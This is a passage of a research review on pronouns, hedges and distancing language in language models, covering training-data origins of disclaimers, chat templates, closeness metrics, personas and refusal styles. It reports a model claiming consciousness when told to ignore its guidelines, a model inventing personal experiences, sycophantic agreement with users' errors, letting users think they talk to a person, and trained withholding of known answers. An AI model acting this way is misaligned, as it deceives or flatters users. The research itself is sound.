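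Bull and colleagues later described the cause in terms of face, the public self-image that also figures in Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness. In *Why Politicians Are Three-Faced* (1996), they argue that a politician has to protect three faces: his own, that of allies and other people who matter to him, and that of his party. Interviewers ask many questions to which any direct answer damages at least one of these. If a minister is asked whether a colleague's policy has failed, saying yes harms the colleague and the party, and saying no makes him look foolish if it plainly has. The theory predicts that politicians will sidestep such questions and answer those that have a safe reply.

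Often sidestepping questions like these is therefore weak evidence about a speaker's character. To find out whether someone is evasive by disposition, an interviewer would also have to ask questions with harmless direct answers and see whether the person dodges those too.

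## Training records: where a model's "I" and its disclaimers come from

Pronouns are useful evidence about people partly because people pay them so little attention. Someone writing to a colleague she dislikes may word the greeting and the request carefully, but she probably won't check how often she has written "we". It is less clear that a chat model's pronouns escape deliberate control, because developers chose much of the text the model learned its style from. But a few models offer evidence that people don't, because their developers have published the training text and copies of the network saved at many points during training. Researchers can use these to find out when a phrase appeared and where it came from.

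### One phrase, from web text to assistant

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of sentences that models produce about themselves, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text from before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2 was trained on later text that includes them, and its developers also released the model after each stage of post-training. Šekrst tested 66 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from before post-training: 34 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 32 of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion.

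Šekrst fixed the forty test items before the main runs. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so twelve items only recorded the probabilities it assigned to certain next words. Ten more were statements such as "I have feelings", each presented in five ways: as a plain question, inside a story about a chatbot, as a quotation whose source the model had to name, as a report of what "the model" replied, and as a question following the claim that the system has no inner life. Each version had 25 continuations, for a total of 1,250 per checkpoint. Another ten items compared the probabilities of matched sentences, such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". The last eight were chat requests, which only the post-trained models received.

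Šekrst then counted phrases in four collections of text. The first was the Pile. The second was Dolma, a close stand-in for the text used to train OLMo's base model. The third was the instruction data, example conversations for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The fourth was the preference data, pairs of better and worse replies for direct preference optimisation, the next stage. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text).

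| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It appears about once in 3.6 billion tokens in Dolma and about once in 375,000 in the instruction data. The preference figures include rejected replies, so they don't show that raters liked the phrase. "I don't have time" shows the opposite pattern, presumably because people are often short of time and assistants rarely have reason to say so.

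Šekrst had expected OLMo to pick up the disclaimer from web text about chatbots, but it didn't. One test item compared six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After four trillion tokens, the base model assigned "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%, much as one would expect from ordinary English. Supervised fine-tuning on only about 0.65 billion tokens raised "feelings" to 25%, level with "access".

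A second measure concerns whether the model writes as a machine or about one:

Ratio = continuations with first-person AI self-ascription / continuations with third-person AI reference

The ratio divides the number of first-person cases, such as "I am an AI", by the number of third-person cases, such as "the chatbot replied". It was 0.008 for Pythia, 0.065 for the OLMo base model and 1.95 for the finished OLMo assistant. Pythia produced only 62 first-person cases in 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read them and found that all 62 were accidental. The OLMo base model produced 765, but 74% of them were in the story about a chatbot, so it could write a chatbot's lines when a story called for them but didn't write as a chatbot by default.

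The evidence most comparable to the pronoun counts in earlier sections comes from matched sentences that differ only in whom they describe. The OLMo base model assigned slightly higher probability to "I feel anxious today" and similar sentences than to the same sentences about "you", "she" or somebody else. After supervised fine-tuning, it assigned them lower probability. The training text shifted in the same direction. First-person openings of this kind outnumbered the others by about five to one in Dolma but only about two to one in the instruction data, perhaps because people who write example answers attend to the user's feelings and seldom mention the assistant's. However, among the seven sentences that Šekrst could check, those whose frequency changed most in the text were not those whose probability changed most in the model. With so few sentences, this may be noise, but it is a reason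 not to assume that phrase counts in the training data fully explain a model's pronouns.

### The part played by the chat template

Going by the ratio, post-training made OLMo about thirty times readier to speak as an AI. But the comparison changed two things at once. The base model received plain text, while the assistant received its questions in a chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Šekrst therefore ran the assistant again without the template. The share of continuations in which it referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, not far above the 1.8% of the final base checkpoint, and the ratio fell from 1.95 to 0.17. Since the ratio at that checkpoint was 0.058, the whole increase splits into two factors:

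1.95 / 0.058 = (0.17 / 0.058) × (1.95 / 0.17), or roughly 34 = 3 × 11

Post-training alone roughly tripled the ratio, and adding the template multiplied the result by eleven. This split is approximate because plain text is unusual input for a chat-trained model. The template also has this effect only because post-training taught the model what should follow it.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found a similar effect in eight pairs of base and post-trained models with one to nine billion parameters. Maczan used an LLM judge to look for disclaimers and claims of experience ("I feel") in replies to prompts that invited the model to talk about itself.

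| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained, with template | 53% | 1% |

More of the trained wording remained without the template here than in OLMo, possibly because all these prompts were about the model. When the prompt was an ordinary question, such as how a combustion engine works, the models hardly referred to themselves in any condition. Most conversations therefore contain few disclaimers to count.

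Even with the template in place, what the OLMo assistant said about itself depended heavily on the request. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the user told it to ignore its guidelines. Asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with details such as river walks and birdsong. It almost never hedged. Šekrst searched the assistant's 1,250 continuations for phrases such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure" and found them in only 12, though the stored text stopped after 300 characters. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for uncertainty about whether they are conscious, so a Claude model that hedges on this may be doing what its developer asked.

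### Style before and after post-training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) suggests that post-training mostly affects the kinds of words counted as stance markers. The researchers had a post-trained model answer 1,000 questions. At each token, they gave the corresponding base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. For Meta's Llama 2, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However", "sorry" and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. The two models differed most near the start of a reply.

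Post-training may still make a large difference to what a user gets. The base model always had the post-trained model's earlier words as context, and a reply that opens with "Thank you for asking!" is easy to continue in the same tone. Some of the changed tokens also determine what the reply does. A reply that begins "I cannot", for example, probably won't give the user an answer.

In an experiment described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a large base model wrote most of each answer, and a much smaller post-trained model supplied a single word wherever the large model's prediction was uncertain. These few words were enough to push the large model towards the narrower range of replies typical of an assistant. Newer kinds of training don't all follow this pattern. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to reasoning and mathematics, and found that a form of reinforcement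 learning changed the base model's choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that what models gain from training in reasoning may go beyond style.

Hedges are a clear example of how training can set the rate of a marker, because researchers have seen training both increase and decrease hedging. Many developers train a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human raters would, and then adjust the chat model to score well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of doubt an average of −1.86. The human raters' dislike of doubt was much milder, with such expressions appearing in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty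 than of doubt, while base models did the reverse.

Sometimes a developer penalises hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which a caption may contain a few words such as "possibly" or "perhaps" for free, usually between one and three. Beyond that, each one costs some of the reward:

New reward = old reward × e^(−0.1 × number of excess hedges)

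Five excess hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value, a penalty meant to stop the model from scoring well with its judge by committing to nothing. Training can also increase hedging by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to prefer the politer of two replies, and the politer replies happened to contain 37% more hedges. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. A chat model trained to maximize these scores might well hedge more with every user, including those it had every reason to answer plainly.

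Grammatical person and tense also depend on training. *ArcANE* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, with a model trained on preferences for role-play. Qwen3-32B narrated in the third person by default, while the role-play model wrote in the first person and the present tense, which the judges preferred. By the self-distancing measure from the Talkspace studies, the role-play model would seem much closer to its own experience, although the difference is one of narrative technique.

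The widest comparison of style is *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025). The researchers gave sixteen models the first 500 words of human texts to continue, then compared the continuations with what the human writers had written next. One of their scales runs from "involved" prose, with frequent use of "you", present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" prose. In English, most models wrote more informational prose than the humans did, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. But only the post-trained models needed an instruction to continue the text, so comparing them with the base models mixes the effects of post-training and the instruction. The study also didn't test models in conversation with a user.

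Milička and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With them, its style resembled that of newer OpenAI models more than its own style under a short instruction. An operator can therefore change a model's style considerably without retraining it. (Models also adapt to the user's wording, though *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned ones generally do so less than base models.)

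By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human feedback had no statistically significant effect on its measure of how far models' style diverges. A measure that adds up many features can miss changes in a few of them, and a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. Still, the finding suggests that some of what people recognise as a chatbot's style is already there before post-training.

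### Testimony and involuntary signs

Šekrst mainly asks whether a model's statements about itself are evidence for what they state, and sets two conditions. The first, reference, requires the "I" in a statement to refer to the system that produced it. The second, causation, requires that the state described helped produce the statement. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" fails the second condition because it would sound the same on a dry day.

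The base models fail the reference condition because their "I" refers to whichever human or fictional chatbot the text suggests. Šekrst leaves open whether the assistant meets it, and more recent work on other models suggests that some can tell their own text from text by others. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models predict the next word more confidently when continuing their own writing than when continuing another model's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in either the assistant's turn or another speaker's. In 13 of 25 models, internal activity distinguished the message in the assistant's turn, and seven of those 13 could also report which message was theirs. Being able to tell who wrote a text doesn't make a model's statement such as "I have no feelings" any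 more reliable.

Causation is the harder condition to meet. Raters compare written replies and can't see any inner state the model may have, so training would reward a false denial as readily as a true one. Šekrst concludes that neither trained denials nor trained claims of consciousness are evidence of whether a model is conscious. Šekrst doesn't claim that inner states play no part in what the model says, only that nobody has shown that they do.

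By contrast, a count of "I" or "we" is meant to pick up signs of the speaker's stance, just as an audience hears nerves in a shaking voice even though the shaking doesn't state anything. The count therefore doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, and most of the reference condition doesn't apply. The part that still applies is a practical rule about whose words to include. If a user asks for a letter of complaint and the model writes "I am very disappointed", the "I" refers to the user, so the researcher should leave it out.

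The causation condition, however, applies in full. The tremor is a sign of nerves only because nerves cause it, and an actor can produce the same tremor without being nervous. To use a low rate of "we" as a sign that a model has disengaged, a researcher has to show that, with the same prompt, the rate would have been different if the model had stayed engaged. Training records can't show this, but they provide another explanation for the low rate, which the researcher has to rule out.

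### A passing state or a trained persona

Wording learned in training could still reveal something about a particular conversation, because training determines how the wording changes with circumstances. The OLMo assistant's changing answers about consciousness show this. If something like reduced effort varied from one conversation to the next, the wording could vary with it. People learn their words from others too, and Šekrst points out that human reports of feelings count as evidence because we have independent grounds for thinking that they vary with the feelings. The records of Pythia and OLMo provide no comparable grounds, so anyone who wants to detect a passing state from wording has to supply them.

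Training history is much less of an obstacle to inferring a persona, because a persona is itself largely a product of training. We would therefore want a marker of it to stay the same from one conversation to the next. The marker can be useful even if the persona didn't cause it, as long as the same training produced both the wording and the conduct, just as you can tell from someone's accent where they went to school.

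There is fairly good evidence that trained self-description is stable. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Agreement with warm statements, such as "even little things can make me happy", rose after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier group of 41 models, scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93. These questionnaire answers show that models describe themselves consistently, but not that a model with a high score treats its users warmly.

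Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, show one case in which training models in how to talk about themselves also changed their conduct. They trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves, for example that they were capable or incapable. The "incapable" models were then about three to six times as likely as the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. The training had changed whether the models gave information they had, which comes close to evasiveness.

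The pronoun itself seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues also presented the same reactions as another person's thoughts, or as first-person entries in the model's own thought record. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the original training raised the choice of answers that fitted the belief by 22 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the third-person version and 13.8 for the first-person record. If "I" had caused the increase, the first-person record should have had a larger effect than the third-person version. Counting uses of "I" would therefore have been a poor way to judge which of these models had changed most.

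A marker can also identify a model's training without showing how the model treats users. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found four em dashes in about 8,000 words by a base Llama model and none in about 9,000 words by the post-trained version. These numbers are too small to prove much, but if the difference held up, it would help tell the two models apart without showing that either was kinder. Rates of "we" could be the same kind of evidence. A developer can reward "we can read the log together" without also rewarding the model for pointing out a mistake the user has missed, which could produce a model that sounds friendly but isn't especially helpful. Testing a persona marker therefore requires comparing many models to check whether those that use the wording also behave accordingly.

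The most complete records come from very small models, which limits both conclusions. Šekrst's traces cover models with about a billion parameters or fewer, apart from a brief check on one with 1.4 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the extra confidence with a model's own text was essentially absent at about two billion parameters and grew with size, so the traced models may have been too small to show it. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, this extra confidence first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text outside that turn.

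The leading companies may also use a training step that published methods lack. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how far a "right?" at the end of a question sways 106 models. Recent frontier models resisted it, but no stage of four openly documented training pipelines produced detectable resistance, and the finished models behaved like older ones. Wording also changes between generations of models, with apologies becoming much rarer, so a marker that identified a persona in one release would need rechecking in the next.

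## Closeness and persona in the ordinary replies of released models

Testing a persona marker requires comparing many models, and researchers have now measured closeness in the everyday replies of dozens of released ones. The measurements show clear differences, but a reply's wording depends on the model, its instructions and what the user asked about, so it takes some care to work out which of these explains a difference.

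### Friend or stranger

Most people can guess whether a message comes from a friend or a stranger without counting anything. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, automated this kind of guess. Their measure HumT estimates how human a text sounds, and SocioT estimates social qualities such as closeness, warmth and status. Both use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to supply probabilities. To score a reply for closeness, their program does the following:

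1. It keeps only the first 300 characters of the reply.
2. It puts "My friend said" in front, and GPT-2 calculates how probable the combined text is. The program repeats this with "partner", "girlfriend", "boyfriend", "husband" and "wife", and adds up the six probabilities.
3. It does the same with "The stranger said".
4. It divides the first result by the second and takes the logarithm.

Closeness = log [ P(close phrases + reply) / P("The stranger said" + reply) ]

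If one reply's ratio is twice another's, its score is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The scores are better for comparing replies than for judging one alone, because the zero point depends on how many phrases are on each side and how common they are. HumT works the same way, comparing "He said" and "She said" with "It said".

This method takes the whole sentence into account, which a word count does not. "Thank you for sharing that" gets a high closeness score, and a sentence about where capybaras live gets a low one. But "David has 2 brothers" and "I am against gun laws" also score high, though neither is friendly to the user. GPT-2's training data presumably included many stories in which friends and spouses say such things, so the score seems to reflect how much a reply resembles everyday talk.

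Cheng and colleagues used LIWC to compare the quarter of texts that scored highest with the quarter that scored lowest. The close texts had more "you", "I" and other personal pronouns, and more social and warm words. The distant ones had more articles, longer words and sentences, and a more analytic style. In SocioT, "you" therefore goes with closeness, as it does in the immediacy tradition, whereas the Talkspace formula counts it as distance. "I" goes with closeness in both SocioT and the Talkspace formula. A reply full of both pronouns would score as very close on SocioT, whether it was about the user or the model.

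To check the scores, four students each labelled 600 texts by the sort of speaker each text seemed to come from. Half were chatbot replies and half were web pages, with 120 texts for each of the five qualities studied. The students agreed well on closeness (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the texts that most of them labelled close had higher scores. They already knew the project, so they may have agreed more than people new to it would have.

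This is decent evidence that SocioT measures how a text sounds to readers. The students labelled isolated texts, so their labels don't measure how the model that wrote a reply would treat somebody. A model that never points out a user's mistakes could score as well as one that always does.

HumT correlated with closeness at 0.87 and with status at −0.80, so replies that sounded human also tended to sound close and low in status. Its correlations with femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45) were weaker. HumT and closeness share about three quarters of their variance, which makes it hard to distinguish a reply that sounds friendly from one that just sounds human. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since the same network produces both scores from the same 300 characters.

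The status score compares how well a reply fits after "He commanded", "He proclaimed" or "He demanded" with how well it fits after "He pleaded", "He mentioned" or "He asked". GPT-2 is likely to predict a question after "He asked", and question marks were among the features of low-status texts. An assistant that asks "What is in the log?" may therefore get a lower score because of the question mark. "I" was also a feature of low-status texts, but that fits the human studies, in which people of lower rank used the word more.

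### Changing the tone without changing the advice

Readers don't always want closeness. Cheng and colleagues examined five collections of competing replies to the same prompts, four judged by people and one by an AI model. In all five, the preferred replies sounded slightly less human on average. The largest gap was about 4%, in a collection rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries. When one user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the rejected reply began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred reply started by listing ways to do it.

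The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 such pairs, all with a preferred reply that sounded less human. The model's HumT scores fell. Its overall score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers, rose from 0.65 to 0.70, though training on randomly chosen pairs raised it almost as much. When 492 people compared replies from before and after the training, they preferred the later replies 40% of the time and the earlier ones 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

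In one prompt from that comparison, a parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model opened by saying it was sorry, while the retrained one opened by remarking that telling a child can be hard. Both then recommended sensitivity and honesty and suggested an approach. Retraining on five hundred examples made the model sound more distant but left much of its advice unchanged, so a developer can evidently adjust this tone without changing how the model treats people.

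Pronoun counts from RewardBench can also mislead. In one of its mathematics sets, "I" occurs in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, presumably because the two groups of answers came from different sources. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that models say "I" when they are confused.

### What to do about "I" and "we"

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four 2024 models for 14 human-like behaviours: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A copy of Gemini played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model. Three LLM judges then checked each reply for 13 of the behaviours, such as claiming a childhood or expressing empathy, and voted on whether each one was present.

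For the remaining behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, the researchers searched the text for ten words, from "I" to "ourselves". Finding words on a fixed list takes no interpretation, so using a judge would presumably have added little except cost. The pronouns were so common that they obscured the other results. Only first-person pronouns and validation, which means affirming the user's feelings or opinions, appeared in more than half of every model's messages. The researchers had classed pronouns as claims to be a person, along with claims to be sentient or to have a family, so a chart of that category would have looked alarming even for a model that used only the pronouns. They also published a second set of charts that left the pronouns out.

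The behaviours that matter more are harder to measure. When three people rated the same message for empathy, they agreed only 56% of the time on average, barely more than expected by chance. Searching for "I" gives the same result every time but shows very little about how the model treats the user.

First-person pronouns and relationship-building didn't always rise together. In a small additional test with GPT-4o, the researchers told the simulated user to be needy or argumentative. The model did slightly more relationship-building with the needy user and used slightly more first-person pronouns with the argumentative one, perhaps because it had more to apologise for and defend.

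The four models had very similar profiles. Their behaviour varied more by topic, and was more human-like in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers or planning. Instructions also made a large difference. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro either to behave in a very human-like way or to avoid doing so. The 1,101 participants, who each chatted with one version, gave the two versions average human-likeness scores of 4.00 and 3.25 out of 5, respectively. The second prompt banned first-person pronouns, but it also banned empathy, friendship and claims to have feelings, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from banning the pronouns.

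A search for "we" also can't tell "we humans need sleep" from "we can read the log together". *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in one of its nine requirements, which are meant to keep models from encouraging unhealthy attachment. It tested 26 models, including September 2026 releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 969 opening messages, some from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from such conversations. Unless the user has asked the model to play a person, the requirement on pronouns forbids wording that implies the model is human, such as "we humans", "our species" or "as people, we tend to". It allows "let's figure this out", "we can work on this together" and "as we discussed".

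Two human raters applying this rule agreed on 19 of 20 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged all the models' replies, agreed with the human raters 87.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 77.5% of the time. A judge with clear instructions can therefore sort the uses of "we" fairly well, although the choice of judge matters.

To measure addressee distance, a researcher would want to count the first-person plurals that Huang and colleagues' rule allows instead of those it forbids, because the allowed uses mostly draw the user into a shared task. "We humans" also includes the user, but only as one person among billions, so it is much weaker evidence of how the model regards that user. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still write "let's" in every reply, so perfect compliance is not evidence of coldness.

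The pronoun requirement separated the models least of the nine. The best and worst models were 39 percentage points apart on it, and more than 50 points apart on each of the others. Results depended strongly on the user's topic. When the conversation was about parenting, the models broke the pronoun rule in 92% of the checks, perhaps because it is so easy to use "we" in general remarks about raising children. That figure overstates how common the wording is, because Huang and colleagues checked a message for a given fault only if ChatGPT or one of three older models had already shown that fault when replying to it.

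### Models that are told to sound like a peer

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's wording becomes like a companion's when an operator tells it to be one. Using posts from people caring for relatives with dementia, they compared replies that other caregivers had written in two online communities with replies from three small models told to respond as a peer. The first four rows of the table give their LIWC results. The last two give the Talkspace formula score and the simple "you" and "we" rate, both calculated from their averages.

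| | Human peers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words per 100 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "We" words per 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "You" words per 100 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Words about the past per 100 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Social distance (from oneself), 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| "You" and "we" per 100 words | 4.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

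As with the invented replies about the server, whether the models seem more distant than people depends on which kind of distance is measured. The models are more distant than the human peers when distance is measured from the self, and GPT-4o-mini is almost as distant as the scale allows. But all three models are closer than the humans when distance is measured by how often they address the reader.

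These differences are large by the standards of pronoun research. Humans and the pooled models differed by 1.04 standard deviations in their use of "I", compared with 0.14 for the best pronoun cue to lying in Hauch's review. A cut-off on "I" alone would correctly sort Φ(0.52), or about 70%, of the replies into human and machine under the same bell-curve assumption as before, which is rough because many replies contain no "I" at all. This would identify whether a human or a model wrote a reply, but it wouldn't show which cared more about the reader.

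The human peers said "I" so often largely because they were describing their own experiences. Goel and colleagues read 1,000 of their replies and found caregivers describing how they had dealt with doctors and insurers, what had worked at mealtimes, and how guilty they had felt about using a care home. One paraphrased reply begins, "I felt guilty too when we decided on memory care". Its past tense counts as distance on the Talkspace scoring, but it probably comforts the reader because it shows that the writer has been through the same thing.

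A model has no personal experiences to draw on, so it can either leave such stories out or make them up. GPT-4o-mini mostly left them out and wrote sentences such as "Many caregivers share these feelings of worry and urgency". MedGemma tended to describe the user's feelings back to them. Llama sometimes claimed, "I've been in similar situations", and its rate of "I" was also the closest to the human rate. Rewarding models for matching human pronoun rates could therefore easily encourage them to invent experiences.

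The instructions also explain the high rate of "you". *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, prints role prompts that appear to be the source of the peer instructions. The peer prompt instructs the model to name what the caregiver is feeling, to refer to the caregiver's specific situation and not to invent scenarios. The first two are hard to do without writing "you", and the third discourages "I".

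### One role in three models

The companion study treats persona as a setting an operator can change. The same three models answered 5,000 caregivers' posts in four roles. Inform explains what may be happening, Coach tells the caregiver what to do next, Relate responds as a compassionate peer, and Listen reflects the caregiver's feelings and asks a question without giving advice. For comparison, the models also answered with no role, and with an instruction only to summarise retrieved information about dementia.

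Goel and colleagues combined LIWC's categories into six broad groups, one of them for pronouns. Relate and Listen raised pronoun use in all three models, especially in Llama and MedGemma. Inform tended to raise the share of words about thinking and explaining, while Coach generally lowered the share of emotional words. The size of these shifts varied by model in all six groups. Listen made replies much shorter, so the researchers adjusted for length, and the main shifts remained.

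The same role shifts pronoun use in the same direction in different models, but by different amounts. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of "be a warm peer" in one model and subtract it from another model's score to find the second model's underlying character.

The study also includes a rough check of how the models behaved. GPT-5-nano judged each reply against a list of faults, including ignoring part of the caregiver's problem, giving inaccurate information, agreeing uncritically and being overconfident. The table shows the average share of these faults it found in replies to posts asking for both information and emotional support.

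| Model | No role | Relate | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.205 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.152 | 0.133 | 0.274 |

Under the Listen prompt, all three models used more pronouns. Llama's share of faults fell by more than half, while GPT-4o-mini's and MedGemma's nearly doubled, so the rise in pronouns was not a reliable sign that a model was treating caregivers better. An LLM judge's list of faults is an imperfect measure of conduct, however, and it may penalise Listen replies for withholding advice, which the prompt requires.

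In a separate test, 125 people rated replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Relate had the highest average for understanding emotions (3.96) and for emotional support (3.83). Listen had the lowest average on all seven questions, including 3.12 for emotional support and 2.50 for useful information. The raters weren't caregivers, who might value being heard more than they did. Even so, the two roles left readers with quite different impressions although both raised pronoun use, apparently because Listen offered so little help.

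### Models, prompts or personas

A count can reveal a persona only if a model's habits occur together and persist. The tests by Huang and colleagues are the most useful here because they cover nine habits in many models. Models that more often expressed emotions also more often presented themselves as a replacement for human company (correlation 0.93). Models that more often let users go on believing they were talking to a person also more often went along with users' mistaken claims (0.87). This second correlation links how a model presents itself to whether it corrects people, and a persona marker depends on links of this kind.

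Stricter training overall could also explain both correlations by reducing unrelated faults together, since several companies' newer models break fewer of the rules than their older ones. The share of checks that Grok models failed fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Grok 3 was the worst of all the models on five of the nine requirements, and Grok 4.7 was the best on five. Because models from the same company can differ this much, knowing which company made a model does little to predict its manner.

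The models' overall scores on real messages closely matched their scores on rewritten ones (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking held up less well in longer conversations (0.73 across 15 models). Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on opening messages to fourteenth of the 16 models tested on longer conversations, mainly because it used much more casual speech and flattery there. The earlier replies in those conversations had come from ChatGPT, so Claude may partly have been continuing ChatGPT's style. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar problem with judging models by their first replies, because for nine of their 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn.

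A model seems to have a fairly stable way of dealing with users, but the evidence comes from totals over many behaviours, and pronouns are among the weaker contributors. Pronoun counts alone respond most clearly to prompts. They can also distinguish models given the same posts and instructions, as when Llama used "I" about eight times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Researchers who don't measure persona in the network's internal activity would need to vary the topic and instructions before attributing such a difference to persona. They would need to check that the models stay in the same order of pronoun use and that their conduct differs accordingly.

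The operator's instructions are often hidden in a finished product, so someone who notices that one app uses "you" twice as often as another can't tell whether the companies trained different characters or just wrote different prompts.

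## Refusals and sidestepped questions in released models

Evasiveness ought to be easier to check than persona, because anyone with the question can see whether the reply answers it. Distancing language would be useful mainly as a shortcut. If models hedged, apologised or turned impersonal whenever they avoided a question, a program could flag the avoidance from the reply's wording without understanding the question.

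An open refusal is the clearest case of a model withholding something, though it isn't evasive. If models use more distancing language when they withhold something, refusals should contain a lot of it.

### How models say no

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models, four of which they counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. The researchers coded the replies in three layers:

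1. The action, meaning whether the reply did all, part or none of what the user asked. Only the content counts, so a reply that announces a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway is not a refusal.
2. The reason, for replies that did none of it. A reply could give no reason, or cite inability, the developer's rules or the ethics of the request.
3. The form, meaning whether the refusal was explicit ("I can't help with that") or left for the user to infer, and which of eleven other features came with it. These include apologies, hedges, criticism of the request and offers of other help.

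Two of the researchers coded 100 replies independently. They agreed perfectly on the first two layers and almost perfectly on the third (average kappa 0.953). An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, then coded the whole set. It matched the agreed human labels for 95% of the actions and 93.5% of the reasons, and did less well on some of the subtler features.

The models did none of what the user asked in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit. The models cited ethics in 70%, the developer's rules in 6% and inability in about 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. The judge found no hedged refusals from any of the 16 models.

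That last result covers only hedges that weakened the refusal itself, as in "I may not be able to do it". A model could refuse flatly, hedge every sentence of the advice that followed, and still score zero. The 100 hand-coded replies also contained no hedged refusals, so they couldn't show how well GPT-5.5 would recognise one. Even so, neither the human coders nor a program that coded thousands more replies found any, so hedged refusals must be rare in these models.

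People tend to do the opposite. Someone turning down a friend usually apologises, hedges or explains at length before saying no, which protects the friend's face. This softening also suggests that the speaker finds refusing awkward and might still be persuaded. By that standard, the models sound like people who either feel no reluctance or want to show disapproval.

But a model doesn't risk a friendship by refusing, and its developer has good reason to make the refusal unmistakable, since "I may not be able to" invites the user to try again. The models that refused so bluntly also offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave some other help in 39%. Their replies were often attempts to continue the conversation, which a person who refuses that firmly is often trying to end.

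### Apologies come and go

Apologies changed more than any other softener. The OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologised in 0–4%. The table gives results for some of the models in the main comparison, with percentages as shares of each model's refusals.

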